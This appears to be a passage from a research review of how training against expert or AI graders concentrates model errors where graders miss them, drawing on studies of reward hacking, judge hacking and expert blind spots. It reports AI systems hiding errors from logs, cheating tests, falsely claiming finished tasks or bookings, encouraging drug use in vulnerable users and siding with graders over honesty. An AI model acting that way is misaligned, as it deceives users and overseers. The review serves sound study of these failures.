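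In the main example, each round multiplies the ratio of right answers to subtle errors by 1.58 under the expert and by 1.13 under the novice. Catching more of the obvious errors would not change that ratio, and on unsolvable questions it would speed up the shift from obvious to subtle errors. Catching more of the subtle errors helps on both kinds of question. If the expert accepted 30% of them instead of 60%, the multiplier on solvable questions would double, and the expert's 12-fold preference for subtle over obvious errors would fall to 6-fold.

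The outcome on unsolvable questions also depends on whether admitting failure earns reward. Suppose the policy admits that it doesn't know in 5% of its answers to these questions, makes obvious errors in 70% and subtle ones in 25%, and the expert accepts 70% of the admissions. The share of subtle errors still rises at first, because the obvious errors disappear. It peaks at 77% after two rounds, which is therefore the worst time to stop training. But the ratio of admissions to subtle errors grows by a factor of 7/6 each round, so admissions outnumber subtle errors after about 11 rounds.

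This result depends heavily on how common admissions are at the start and how often the grader accepts them. If the policy started with only 0.5% admissions, they would take 26 rounds to pull ahead. If the expert accepted half of the admissions, they would never catch up. They would also never catch up if the novice accepted 70% of them, because the novice accepts 80% of subtle errors.

A generous reward for saying "I don't know" also has a drawback. On the solvable questions, the expert accepts 64.5% of the policy's starting answers, so answering earns less on average than the 70% given for an admission. This does little harm if training can make the right answers more probable. But if the policy can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones and learns only whether to try, it will learn to give up on questions that it gets right 60% of the time. Bottman and Oblomkov treat "I don't know"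 as another reply that is rewarded without being checked, so the same threshold applies.

They also found that developers can reward the honest reply too much. When an attempt to report a bug earned three times as much reward on average as the bluff, both of their code models called about half of the correct programs buggy.

### The claim that optimisation concentrates mistakes

Even the best reviewers struggle with research on making AI safe. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, UK AI Security Institute, May 2026) considers a plan in which AI agents take over more and more of this research. The research leads to an estimate of how likely it is that the next generation of agents is not secretly pursuing its own goals. The paper argues that this estimate could be convincing but badly wrong even if no agent tries to sabotage it.

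One of their reasons is optimisation pressure. Training pushes the agents' work towards winning human approval more strongly than anything pushes human research to do so, and any mistakes in the agents' work will therefore be concentrated among those that reviewers are least likely to catch.

In the simple model, training shifts errors toward what the grader misses, in the sense that the ratio of subtle to obvious errors rises every round. This happens on both solvable and unsolvable questions, as long as the grader accepts subtle errors more often than obvious ones. The ratio rises faster if the grader improves only at catching obvious errors.

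On the solvable questions in the example, expert grading made subtle errors nearly the only ones left, but it also cut them from 10% to 1.6%. Bowkis and colleagues say only that reviewed AI research could contain more errors than equivalent human research, and their argument depends on tasks that lack clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. One example is deciding how much an honesty test reveals about a model's behaviour in situations too dangerous to try out. On such tasks, reviewers may accept right and subtly wrong conclusions at almost the same rate. Training would then remove subtle errors very slowly or not at all, even when the model could reach the right conclusion.

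They also expect agents to make some mistakes unlike human ones, so reviewers may struggle to spot them. Whether training favours such a mistake depends on how often reviewers accept it, and a strange mistake can also be easy to spot.

The paper argues that the errors that survive training are concentrated among those graders miss, but it does not measure this. Its evidence about current models is mixed. For impossible coding tasks, where the model cannot reach a right answer at all, it cites figures from the developers: Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. Evidently training had not taught the models to admit failure reliably. But Bowkis and colleagues concede that many such errors are currently fairly easy to catch. Long training against careful reviewers should have left few easily caught errors, so either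 that training had not gone far or the reward came from something less careful than a human reviewer.

To study the problem, they suggest using tasks that a specialist can judge and a non-specialist can't, and treating the specialist's verdict as the truth. This would show how much various aids help non-specialists, but it couldn't show whether training against expert graders moves errors to what experts miss, because experts would again define the truth. They also suggest giving agents research problems that people solved after the agents' training data ends, which is better suited to detecting such a shift because the known solution can serve as the check.

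### Qualities and evidence that graders leave out

The quality of a real answer usually depends on several things. A medical answer, for example, can give the correct dose but leave out a warning. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a person who cares about several attributes of the world but can include only some of them in an AI system's objective. Because resources are limited, the system must trade attributes off against each other. They prove that if the system settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the objective will be at its lowest possible level. Otherwise the system could score higher by reducing a missing attribute further and using the freed resources to increase an included one.

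Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and the squares of the four amounts can add up to no more than 100. A balanced state has 5 units of each, for a total value of 20. If the objective includes only revenue and engagement, and no amount can fall below zero, the optimum has about 7.1 units of each and none of the other two, for a total of 14.1. In the researchers' run, which started with high diversity and well-being, the true value rose at first and then fell. It ended below its starting point whichever two attributes they put in the objective.

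If an expert checks the diagnosis and the dose but never opens the cited papers, the reward doesn't depend on whether the citations are accurate. Their accuracy may suffer if it competes with what the expert does check. For example, a policy that has to keep its answers short may drop a warning the expert doesn't check for to make room for detail the expert rewards. But if finding the right paper also makes the dose more accurate, rewarding the dose will improve the citations too.

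Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also work out when pursuing an incomplete objective makes outcomes arbitrarily bad. This can happen only if an attribute missing from the objective can fall very far. In a single written answer, an attribute such as including a warning can fall less far, since the worst case is that the warning is left out.

One remedy they analyse is to change the objective regularly, each time including the attributes whose improvement is currently worth most relative to the resources it takes. They prove that this brings gains while the system stays close to its current state, provided it doesn't waste resources. For expert grading, this would mean changing what experts check as the policy changes, instead of fixing a list at the start.

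Some qualities are beyond any grader because the evidence is missing. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse RLHF with graders who see only part of what happened and rely on their beliefs about the rest. Training then maximises how good the policy's behaviour looks under those beliefs. Lang's team define two ways in which this goes wrong, both relative to a reference policy, which in their main result is the truly best one:

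- **Deceptive inflation:** the policy looks better than the reference, and graders overestimate it by more on average.
- **Overjustification:** graders underestimate the policy by less than they underestimate the reference, but it is worth less in truth, typically because it spends effort on making its work visible.

The paper proves that whenever RLHF prefers a policy that isn't truly optimal to one that is, the preferred policy shows at least one of these failures. The proof assumes that what happened fully determines what graders see.

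In the paper's main example, an agent installs a graphics driver and then CUDA, a toolkit for computing on graphics cards. The agent can redirect error messages away from the log. When the log doesn't mention CUDA, the grader can't tell whether the agent hid a failed installation or never attempted one. A grader who considers hiding unlikely will rate this log above one that shows an error, so training teaches the agent to hide errors. This doesn't happen if the grader is suspicious enough, and in simulations the agent's behaviour changed at exactly the level of suspicion the theory predicted.

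A grader can also be too suspicious. In a companion example, a successful installation normally produces no log output. A grader who distrusts this teaches the agent to print long logs that the grader doesn't want to read.

Experts may well have better beliefs about what a silent log means. Lang and colleagues show that if graders know exactly how the policy behaves and reason perfectly, apparent and true value agree on average. But the policy changes during training, so experts would have to keep updating their beliefs. Some information is also unavailable however good those beliefs are. A successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, so no amount of feedback can show which the grader would prefer.

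The selection model gives a similar result. If two answers look identical to the grader, the grader accepts them equally often, and training never changes the ratio between them. If the expert in the example could not distinguish subtle errors from right answers at all, subtle errors on the solvable questions would rise from 10% to about 14%, because the obvious errors would disappear.

### Whether the policy has to know its grader

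Selection alone is enough to produce the effects described so far, even if the policy has no information about who grades it, much as a moth's colouring can match tree bark without the moth knowing anything about birds. But models can also learn to treat different graders differently.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained small language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users talked to the model as they might to a therapist, and some rewarded it for encouraging harmful behaviour such as drug use. Even when only 2% of users did this, the model learned to recognise them from details of their background and encouraged only them, giving everyone else appropriate advice. It scored no worse on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity than it had before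 this training.

In another setting, the model tried to book a ticket and failed, and users tended to give bad ratings if it told them so. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. The researchers then added a stricter judge, which is closer to an expert grader: another language model that filtered harmful conversations out of the training data. The trained model stopped lying and instead steered users away from booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to travel in such weather.

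This looks a lot like displacement, since a better check removed the behaviour it could catch and a less noticeable behaviour replaced it. However, the users and the judge were both language models, and the filter only removed training examples, whereas an expert grader would also supply the reward.

Williams and colleagues point out that paid graders are harder to exploit in this way. A model usually has no information about the individual who will grade it, so it gains only from tactics that work on average across all graders. Graders who converse with the model are an exception, because they reveal something about themselves. Expert grading may weaken the protection slightly. If a developer sends medical questions to physicians and legal ones to lawyers, the model can infer from a question's subject what kind of person will judge its answer. The blind spots that physicians share then affect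 the grading of every medical answer, with no lay graders to offset them.

A model could also act on what it believes about its grader. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking and distinguishes it from behaviour that merely happens to score well. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, made two copies each of several versions of OpenAI's o3 model, taken from different stages of one reinforcement learning run without safety training. They trained one copy on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other on documents in which these preferences are reversed. Any difference in behaviour between the copies shows whether the model follows the grader's preferences or the leadership's.

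The test task forced the model to choose between keeping a promise to be honest and breaking it to finish the job. At an earlier stage of the run, the copy that had learned that the grader rewards finishing broke its promise 40% of the time, compared with 24% for the other copy. At a late stage, the figures were 87% and 9%. On 14 coding tasks, where the conflict was over harmless style choices, the model also sided with the grader more often on average as training went on. Its preferences between other authorities, such as users and the company's leadership, changed comparatively little.

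Højmark and colleagues suggest that satisfying the grader spreads because it is a general strategy that scores well in many different environments. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion from a toy model, where more varied training lets reasoning about reward become dominant even if it is very rare at the start. Expert grading across dozens of professions would provide this kind of variety.

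A policy that seeks reward could get around two limits of the selection model. Information about who grades it could shift its answers towards the errors that experts accept at once, rather than over many rounds. It could also produce kinds of answer it had hardly ever given before. But the graders in the o3 experiments were automatic and the tasks involved code, where a passing test is an easy target. To exploit a physician in the same way, a model would need accurate beliefs about what physicians overlook.

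## Which errors experts catch and which they miss

The worked example in the previous section used invented acceptance rates. Psychologists, medical researchers and, more recently, AI researchers have measured real ones by giving experts material with a known flaw and counting how many notice it. No model was learning from these experts, so the results can't establish what training does, but they do indicate which weaknesses in expert grading a policy could exploit.

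Reports of expert failure often leave out the comparison with novices. Novices may overlook the same error as often as experts or more often, which makes it a shared miss. It is hard to find good examples of expert-only misses, which are errors that experts overlook more often than novices do.

When lay graders catch errors that experts miss, a developer has a reason to keep some lay graders. Errors that both groups miss give no such reason, but training against expert graders can still move a model's errors there, as it did on the unsolvable questions in the worked example.

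### Cues that stop working on experts

Weisberg and colleagues (2008) tested whether irrelevant neuroscience makes an explanation more convincing. Participants rated explanations of psychological findings, such as the finding that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. A good explanation was that people have trouble taking the viewpoint of someone who doesn't know the fact. A bad one merely repeated that people are poor judges of what others know. Some versions added that brain scans point to circuits in the frontal lobe, which doesn't explain the finding.

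*Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) summarises the results of a study of 81 novices, 22 students in a cognitive neuroscience class and 48 neuroscience experts. All three groups preferred the good explanations. Adding irrelevant neuroscience raised the ratings of bad explanations among novices and students, but not among experts, who rated good explanations lower when they contained it. Taking a class in the subject evidently didn't protect the students enough, though 22 people is a small group.

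Väth and colleagues then ran their own test with 430 people at six levels of expertise, from no high school diploma to postdoctoral researchers and professors in neuroscience. Each rated up to four explanations on a scale from −3 to 3. The neuroscience raised ratings most among the least expert people, and this benefit shrank as expertise rose. According to the coefficients of their statistical model, the benefit reaches zero between a degree in natural science and a doctorate in neuroscience.

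In the same study, good explanations averaged 0.89 and bad ones 0.20 across all participants, and the gap did not grow significantly with expertise. Some experts gave 2 or 3 points to explanations that only restated the finding. So expertise removed the appeal of talk about the brain, but it did not measurably improve people's ability to notice that an explanation explained nothing.

Other experts have done better on that count. In *Does expertise moderate the seductive allure of reductive explanations?*, Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor (2019) recruited 580 people with graduate-level training in six sciences and philosophy. They tested a broader version of the same cue, the needless mention of a more basic science, such as chemistry in an explanation of something biological. Väth and colleagues report that these experts rated good explanations 1.53 on average and bad ones −0.66, a gap about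 three times as wide as in their own study. But ratings of bad explanations varied so much, with a standard deviation of almost 2 points, that some must have been positive.

The neuroscience cue may be weak. Väth and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 60 experiments with 13,800 participants that found only a mild effect on laypeople. In their own classroom experiment, which used a single finding, 887 undergraduates rated the good explanation lower with neuroscience (0.28) than without it (0.83), on a scale from −2 to 2. *Does Reductive Information Increase Satisfaction With Scientific Explanations?* (2025) describes three preregistered experiments that failed to reproduce the wider effect of reductive information.

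A weak cue can still matter in training, because its effect compounds over rounds of selection. If graders accept answers with the cue only 5% more often than equally good answers without it, the ratio of answers with the cue to answers without it grows more than elevenfold over 50 rounds of filtering. Graders unaffected by the cue would stop that growth.

### Protection depends on where the cue comes from

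After moving from pure mathematics into social science, Eriksson came to suspect that researchers there were too impressed by equations. He tested this in *The nonsense math effect* (2012) with 200 American adults recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. All said they had a postgraduate degree and experience of reading research. Each read the abstracts of two real studies, one about food sharing among foragers in the Torres Strait and one about how a criminal record affects job seekers, and rated the quality of each study from 0 to 100.

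For each participant, one of the two abstracts, chosen at random, ended with an extra sentence that mentioned a mathematical model of "sequential effects" and gave an equation. Eriksson had adapted the equation from an unrelated paper on reaction times. Neither abstract otherwise mentioned sequential effects or anything the symbols could stand for.

| Field of the participant's degree | Participants | Average gain from the equation |
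|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 points |
| Medicine | 16 | +3.0 points |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | +6.6 points |
| Other, such as education | 31 | +13.9 points |

Only the last two gains are statistically distinguishable from zero, and at about 0.3 and 0.6 standard deviations they are moderate at most. The equation had at least as large an effect on people who had read more than 100 research reports as on those who had read 10 to 100.

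The two studies came from anthropology and sociology, so the equation misled the participants whose training was closest to the subject, but not the engineers and scientists. Knowing mathematics, rather than the field of the research, seems to have protected people. Eriksson points out that people with science degrees may differ from the others in some way besides mathematical training. "Humanities and social science" is also a broad category, and probably few of the 84 people in it were anthropologists or sociologists.

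Everyone did the same task, which took around five minutes, so time can't explain the difference between fields. Reading for longer might have helped some of the people who were misled by the equation, but they would still have had to recognise that it was meaningless.

Developers usually match expert graders to the subject of the question, but the model's answer can draw on other fields. A physician may have to grade a treatment recommendation that rests on a statistical argument, and a lawyer may have to grade legal advice that rests on an economic estimate. Graders can judge the parts of an answer outside their field only as well-educated laypeople.

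Even the scientists and engineers, who should have been able to see that the equation had no connection with the abstract, took off only 1.3 points on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Graders like these wouldn't reward irrelevant equations, but their scores wouldn't train a policy to leave them out either.

### Gorillas in lungs and fingerprints

Inattentional blindness is failing to see something in plain view because one's attention is elsewhere. In the best-known demonstration, people count the passes in a basketball video, and many fail to notice a person in a gorilla suit walking through the scene.

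Drew and colleagues (2013) asked radiologists and novices to look for suspicious nodules in CT scans of lungs, and inserted a picture of a gorilla into a handful of the slices, close to a nodule. Only 4 of the 24 radiologists noticed it. None of the novices did, according to Robson and Tangen (2023), in *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*. Experts and laypeople therefore shared this miss, and the experts did better. Even so, writers often cite the result as evidence that expertise blinds people.

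Radiologists also miss things they would want to find. The review *Inattentional blindness in medicine* includes experiments in which the unexpected object was clinically relevant, such as a large breast mass. It also mentions an older finding that noticing one abnormality makes radiologists less likely to notice others. The same effect in a grader would do little damage if the grader only accepted or rejected whole answers, because one error is enough to reject an answer. It would do more damage if the grader scored each part separately or corrected the answer for use as a training example.

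Robson and Tangen looked for a case in which experts would do worse than novices, and found one. They tested 40 fingerprint analysts from Australian forensic agencies, with an average of ten years' experience, and 40 novices from a university community. Everyone compared six pairs of prints and decided whether each pair came from the same finger. One print in the last pair contained the silhouette of a gorilla. For half of the participants, the gorilla was a centimetre high and sat in a smudged or unremarkable area near the edge. For the other half, it covered nearly the whole print, and the researchers had blended it in to look like thickened ridges.

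Six of 20 analysts and four of 20 novices noticed the small gorilla, which is not a significant difference. Two of 20 analysts noticed the large one, compared with nine of 20 novices.

Nobody had a time limit, and the analysts spent an average of 108 seconds on the last pair, about twice as long as the novices, so they weren't short of time. They also knew what a gorilla looks like. Robson and Tangen's explanation is that analysts learn to see through variations in pressure and inking, because these differ even between impressions of the same finger. The researchers had disguised the large gorilla as this kind of variation.

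They argue the same habit probably helps analysts at their real job. Across the six pairs, the analysts were right 93% of the time and the novices 69%. The analysts never declared a match between prints from different fingers, an error novices made on about a quarter of such pairs.

The result is only suggestive. Each group had just 20 people, and the result is not statistically significant if people who described the gorilla correctly only when asked afterwards are excluded from the count. The analysts were also about twice as old as the novices, and inattentional blindness may increase with age. Robson and Tangen reply that age should also have hurt the analysts with the small gorilla, and it didn't. An exploratory analysis confirmed that the gap between analysts and novices differed between the two gorillas.

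A more important reservation for grading is that the gorilla was irrelevant to the task, so an analyst who ignored it could still give the right verdict on the fingerprints. The same habit would mislead a grader only if an error sat in something that experts have good reason to skip. For example, a lawyer might skim a contract's standard clauses, which a nervous layperson would read line by line. A policy that put its mistakes in those clauses would then score higher with the lawyer than with the layperson. This is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it.

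Experts don't generally notice fewer unexpected things than novices do. Robson and Tangen cite a study in which skilled basketball players were more likely than novices to notice the gorilla in the video, and several others that found no significant difference.

### The familiar solution in chess

Experts can also overlook something because they have already recognised something else. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008), in *Inflexibility of experts*, gave chess players positions with two winning solutions, one a well-known pattern and the other less familiar but better. Many strong players found the familiar solution and never saw the better one. Psychologists call this the Einstellung effect.

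In one version, the familiar solution was the smothered mate, a standard way of trapping a king behind its own pieces, but a faster checkmate was available. According to Scientific American's *Why Your First Idea Can Blind You to a Better One*, the players took 37 seconds on average, and all of them insisted that the smothered mate was the quickest. The researchers then showed them a position in which only the faster checkmate worked, and they found it easily. One player refused to believe that the same checkmate had been available in the earlier position.

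These players had the necessary knowledge, and more time might not have helped them much. In a later paper, *The mechanism of the einstellung (set) effect*, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2010) report that the first idea directed players' eyes towards information that fitted it and away from information that didn't, even while the players believed they were looking for alternatives.

Bilalić and colleagues measured the effect by asking how much weaker a player would have to be to do equally badly on a position with only the better solution. The answer was about three standard deviations of chess strength. The weaker players had an easier task, because nothing in their position distracted them, so this doesn't show that experts do worse than weak players on the same position. This is another error that experts share with weaker players, though stronger players resisted the distraction better when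 it was present.

An older experiment by Saariluoma (1990), which the same paper reviews, found that players often missed the best solution when a familiar but inferior one was available. In those positions, only 11% of the solutions players chose were the best one. A second, equally skilled group saw similar positions in which moving one piece had disabled the familiar solution, and 69% of its players found the best one. Each group had only six players, but the difference is very large.

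The paper also reviews three cases in which experience did seem to be a disadvantage:

- People who knew more about baseball did worse on word-association puzzles when their baseball knowledge suggested a wrong answer.
- Waitresses and bartenders were less accurate than others at judging the angle of the water surface in a tilted container, although a better-controlled replication found the opposite.
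- Expert bridge players had more trouble than novices in adapting to deep changes in the rules, although they still played better.

Bilalić and colleagues object that none of these people were working in the field where they were experts. A baseball fan is not an expert in word puzzles, and bridge with new rules is a new game. This is a fair defence of experts, but expert graders can face a similar problem. An ordinary-looking question with one unusual condition is rather like a familiar game with a changed rule. If a policy gives the standard answer to such a question, an expert may recognise that answer and approve it. Laypeople probably wouldn't do any better, since most of them wouldn't notice the unusual condition either.

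### Planted errors in papers and in AI verdicts

Reviewing a scientific paper is much closer to grading a written answer than the chess and gorilla tasks are, because the reviewer reads someone else's argument and decides whether it holds. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) ran a randomised trial with 607 reviewers for the BMJ, a general medical journal. They planted major and minor errors in papers to learn which ones reviewers missed and whether training helped. All the participants were reviewers, so the trial can show that reviewers missed errors, but not that only experts would miss them.

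Later evidence suggests that training does little to help reviewers catch the errors they miss. A Cochrane review of medical evidence, which combined ten studies covering 722 reviewers and 491 manuscripts, concluded that training may slightly improve reviewers' ability to detect errors. Emails reminding reviewers to check papers against reporting checklists probably made little or no difference to how completely the papers reported their research.

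A more recent experiment used errors in AI output. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) built an AI judge that scores teaching videos from 1 to 5 on qualities such as factual accuracy, vocabulary and pacing. Twelve raters from Taiwanese universities, all with a degree and teaching experience, first watched 12 videos on physics, biology, mathematics and computer science and scored them alone. Then they saw the AI's scores and reasons, and marked how far they agreed with each.

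The researchers had replaced some of the AI's scores with wrong ones, each at least two points away from the original, and 26 of these were usable in the analysis. The raters knew that the AI could be wrong but not that anyone had tampered with its scores. They caught 44% of the planted errors, meaning they rated their agreement with the score as 1 or 2 out of 5. They also flagged 10% of the AI's correct scores.

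Conditions favoured catching errors, because the raters had already watched the videos and committed to their own scores. Dong and colleagues had also discarded planted errors that a rater could recognise only with knowledge from outside the video. So a lack of subject knowledge can't explain most of the misses, but the experiment can't show whether the cause was hurry, inattention or politeness towards the machine.

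Larger errors were easier to catch, but not by as much as one might hope:

| Size of the planted error | Share caught |
|---|---|
| 2 points | 29% |
| 3 points | 41% |
| 4 points | 55% |

Raters caught 51% of the scores that were too generous and 40% of those that were too harsh. Generous errors are more dangerous in training because they reward bad material. Raters missed 45% of even the four-point errors, which on a five-point scale turn the best possible score into the worst, or the reverse.

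If these rates carried over to training, the policy would lose its large errors faster than its small ones, so a larger share of the remaining errors would be small. That is a comparatively mild form of concentration, provided that small errors also do less harm. This may often be true in teaching, but a misplaced decimal point in a prescription can be the most harmful error in it.

The 44% probably overstates somewhat how often the raters missed errors. Teaching quality is partly a matter of taste, and the raters' scores agreed only moderately before they saw the AI's. A single researcher set the correct scores after reading both the humans' ratings and the AI's comments. A rater who marked agreement as a neutral 3 was also counted as having missed the error.

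Noticing an error also did little to change the raters' own scores. They revised 21% of their ratings where the AI's score was a planted error and 17% where it was correct. Only 17% of the revisions in response to planted errors moved towards the wrong score. Raters who had already given their own score were evidently hard to mislead, even when they failed to object to the error.

One video contained an error that nobody had planted. In explaining meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, the narrator said that DNA is copied in the first phase of division, when it is copied before division begins. All 12 raters accepted the explanation as essentially correct, though one commented that they didn't know enough to judge it. The AI judge caught the error. Unlike most of the misses on planted errors, this one happened because the raters lacked the relevant knowledge. They were experienced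 teachers, but a biology teacher would have been much more likely to catch it.

Dong and colleagues count up to 16 cases in which the AI may have seen something the raters overlooked, though they warn that some may be ordinary disagreements. They didn't have non-experts judge the planted errors, so their experiment can't reveal errors that only experts miss.

Two studies described earlier compare more and less expert people on the same wrong AI answers or advice, and the experts did better in both. But in the study by Shekar and colleagues, physicians decided which answers counted as inaccurate, so the study could not identify answers that fooled physicians but not the public. The mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues used an independent standard, and the most experienced readers' errors were again ones that less experienced readers also made.

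### Proofs with enough time and the right specialist

*QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to showing what experts can do when they have both knowledge and time. Five AI models from 2025 wrote proofs for 272 advanced undergraduate or early graduate mathematics problems. The 48 graders had doctoral-level training, ranging from PhD coursework to a completed PhD, and were assigned only problems from areas in which they publish. Two graders marked each proof independently where possible, and a third settled disagreements. The marking took more than 1,000 hours, or about 45 minutes of expert time per proof, whereas the student programmers who judged code for Wen and colleagues had ten minutes.

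The graders passed 67.7% of the proofs. Many of the proofs they marked down were near misses, with a sound overall structure but a small, fatal gap. For example, a proof might confuse pointwise with uniform convergence. A sequence of functions converges pointwise if it converges at each point separately, and uniformly if it converges everywhere at a common rate. A proof that needs uniform convergence but establishes only pointwise convergence can look entirely professional. A lay reader could not catch the error, and a mathematician in a hurry might miss it.

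The seven AI judges in the study often missed errors that the experts had caught. GPT-5.2 Pro, which the researchers consider the strongest of them, passed 38.0% of the proofs that the experts had failed, and Llama 4 Maverick passed 74.8%. Newer models have since replaced these judges, but the comparison shows that a grader can know a great deal of mathematics and still miss flaws that specialists catch.

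Gonzalez and colleagues treat the experts' verdicts as the truth, so we don't know how many flaws the experts missed. Double marking helps only if the two graders tend to miss different things. Suppose each overlooks 20% of fatal gaps. If their misses are independent, both will overlook the same gap only 4% of the time. If specialists in the area tend to overlook the same gaps, the figure stays close to 20%. The third grader doesn't help with gaps that both graders miss, because the two don't disagree about them.

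Experts may miss errors in a written answer because they fill in skipped steps themselves. In complex analysis, some AI judges gave lower marks than the experts did, by about 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. Gonzalez and colleagues think the experts accepted skipped steps that any specialist can fill in, while the AI judges deducted marks for them. The experts were presumably right in most cases. But a specialist who supplies a missing step from memory is judging a more complete proof than the one written, and might overlook an error there. A student who couldn't supply the step would have to check whether it was true, and so might catch the error. The study doesn't measure how often this happens.

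Most of the flaws that experts missed in these studies were ones that novices also missed, or came from studies that included no novices. The only clear case of experts missing something that novices caught is the large gorilla in the fingerprint, which did not affect whether the prints matched.

| Kind of flaw or cue | Who catches or resists it | What those who miss it seem to lack | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
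| Irrelevant jargon from the expert's own field | Experts resist it, and novices sometimes don't | Knowledge | Weisberg and colleagues; Väth and colleagues |
| Meaningless equation in a social science abstract | Scientists and engineers resist it, and social scientists often don't | Knowledge of mathematics, probably | Eriksson |
| Unexpected object in a lung scan | Few radiologists and no novices | Attention | Drew and colleagues |
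| Oddity disguised as variation that experts ignore | Novices more often than experts | Attention, not time | Robson and Tangen |
| Better solution behind a familiar one | Stronger players more often than weaker ones | Attention, not knowledge | Bilalić and colleagues |
| Wrong score from an AI judge | Experienced teachers, 44% of the time; novices not tested | Time or attention, mostly | Dong and colleagues |
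| Factual error outside the rater's subject | None of 12 experienced teachers | Knowledge | Dong and colleagues |
| Small fatal gap in a proof | Matched specialists with ample time, at an unknown rate | Not measured | Gonzalez and colleagues |

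## What happens when models train against a more capable judge

The only studies that compare weaker and stronger graders during training seem to use AI judges, which are language models that grade answers in place of people. An AI judge is cheap enough to grade every answer in hundreds of training runs, and researchers can swap it for a stronger one without changing anything else.

Such experiments can test whether the selection effect from the worked example occurs in real training, and whether a better grader weakens it. They can't measure how often a physician would accept a trained model's errors. Most of these judges are small models that give a verdict without working through the problem. They also learned from much of the same text as the policies they grade, so judge and policy may share more mistakes than a physician and a chatbot do. And the judges don't learn during training,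 whereas a person who sees the same trick many times may start to recognize it.

In 2022, before these judges existed, Gao, Schulman and Hilton used reward models of different sizes to study whether a better reward leaves training less to exploit. Training first improved the policy's answers, then made them worse as it continued to exploit the reward model's mistakes. Wang (2026) reports in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* that larger reward models suffered less from this. The size of the policy made little difference, though Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes and noted that other internal results conflicted with this finding.

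### Eight judges and two small policies

Wang trained two policies, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on the grade-school word problems in GSM8K. At the start they solved 33% and 61% of the held-out problems. The eight judges had between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters and came from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families. Each judge received the problem and the proposed solution but not the correct answer, and the policy's reward was the judge's estimated probability that the solution was right. Wang ran 12 pairings of policy and judge, two to four times each.

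To compare judges fairly, Wang set each judge's threshold so that it accepted 80% of right answers before training, and then kept it fixed. The table shows the results for the smaller policy. The second column gives each judge's initial ability, measured as how often it scored a right answer above a wrong one, where guessing would give 50%.

| Judge | Initial ability | False acceptance before training | False acceptance late in training | Policy's final accuracy |
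|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 74% | 45% | 99% | 9% |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 76% | 43% | 99% | 2% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 76% | 45% | 91% | 11% |
| OLMo-2, 7 billion | 83% | 27% | 89% | 21% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 84% | 28% | 76% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 84% | 27% | 86% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 89% | 16% | 47% | 33% |

Better judges clearly helped. The policy lost most of its accuracy when trained against the weakest judges but none when trained against the best. Across the 12 pairings, a judge's initial ability correlated at −0.69 with how much training raised its false acceptance rate. The larger judge within each family was more robust, but size was a poor guide across families, as the three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters show.

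Even so, the best judge's false acceptance rate rose from 16% to 47% with the smaller policy and from 22% to 54% with the larger one. Under this judge, the smaller policy's training answers rose from about 23% correct to a peak of 47%, so wrong answers fell from roughly 77 to 53 per 100. The judge accepted about 12 of the 77 and about 25 of the 53. Total errors fell, but the number the judge missed about doubled, which looks like displacement.

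The rise in accuracy also overstates how much the policy improved. During training, the program samples answers at random according to the policy's probabilities. Wang found that by step 50 the samples had changed mainly by clustering on each question's most likely answer, and that these answers were right about as often as before.

Wang repeated the training with true correctness as the reward, as Wen and colleagues had done, and the larger policy's accuracy on held-out problems rose by 5.4 points. None of the 12 pairings with a judge gained more than 4 points, and most of those gains had disappeared by the end of training. The judges' mistakes therefore seem to have limited how much the larger policy learned. The smaller policy gained only 2.2 points with true correctness as the reward, which could be chance, so its accuracy may have stayed flat under the judges because it had little left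 to learn in so short a run.

Testing for displacement requires comparing errors before and after training, and also counting how many errors the 7-billion-parameter judge misses in policies trained under weaker judges. Wang ran a similar test, but with a Llama judge as the outside examiner. The Llama judge accepted wrong answers that had fooled the weakest Qwen judge hardly more often than it accepted the policies' original errors, or even less often. It accepted wrong answers that had fooled the two stronger Qwen judges at a somewhat higher rate. This suggests that a stronger judge selects errors that are more convincing in general, although a few of the answers from the strongest judge's runs were correct but misread by the scoring program.

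The errors themselves show no such trend. Wang examined 20 accepted answers from each of 11 pairings. In 127 of the 220, the first error was a wrong plan, such as a missing step, and in 54 it was a slip in arithmetic. For example, one solution that the best judge accepted worked out correctly that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but then added these up to 31 instead of 41. Slips made up 10 of 40 answers under the weakest Qwen judge, 12 of 40 under the middle one and 9 of 40 under the strongest, whereas one would expect fewer under stronger judges if those judges had pushed the policy towards subtler errors. The samples are small, and a slip at the end of an otherwise tidy solution may be harder to notice than it sounds.

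To test whether being far ahead of the policy protects a judge from exploitation, Wang compared pairings in which the less able judge had the larger lead. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge was further ahead of the smaller policy than the 7-billion-parameter judge was of the larger policy, yet training got halfway to completely fooling the 3-billion-parameter judge 3.5 times sooner. A second such pair gave the same result. This suggests that a grader's lead over the model matters less than how well the grader can tell right answers from wrong ones.

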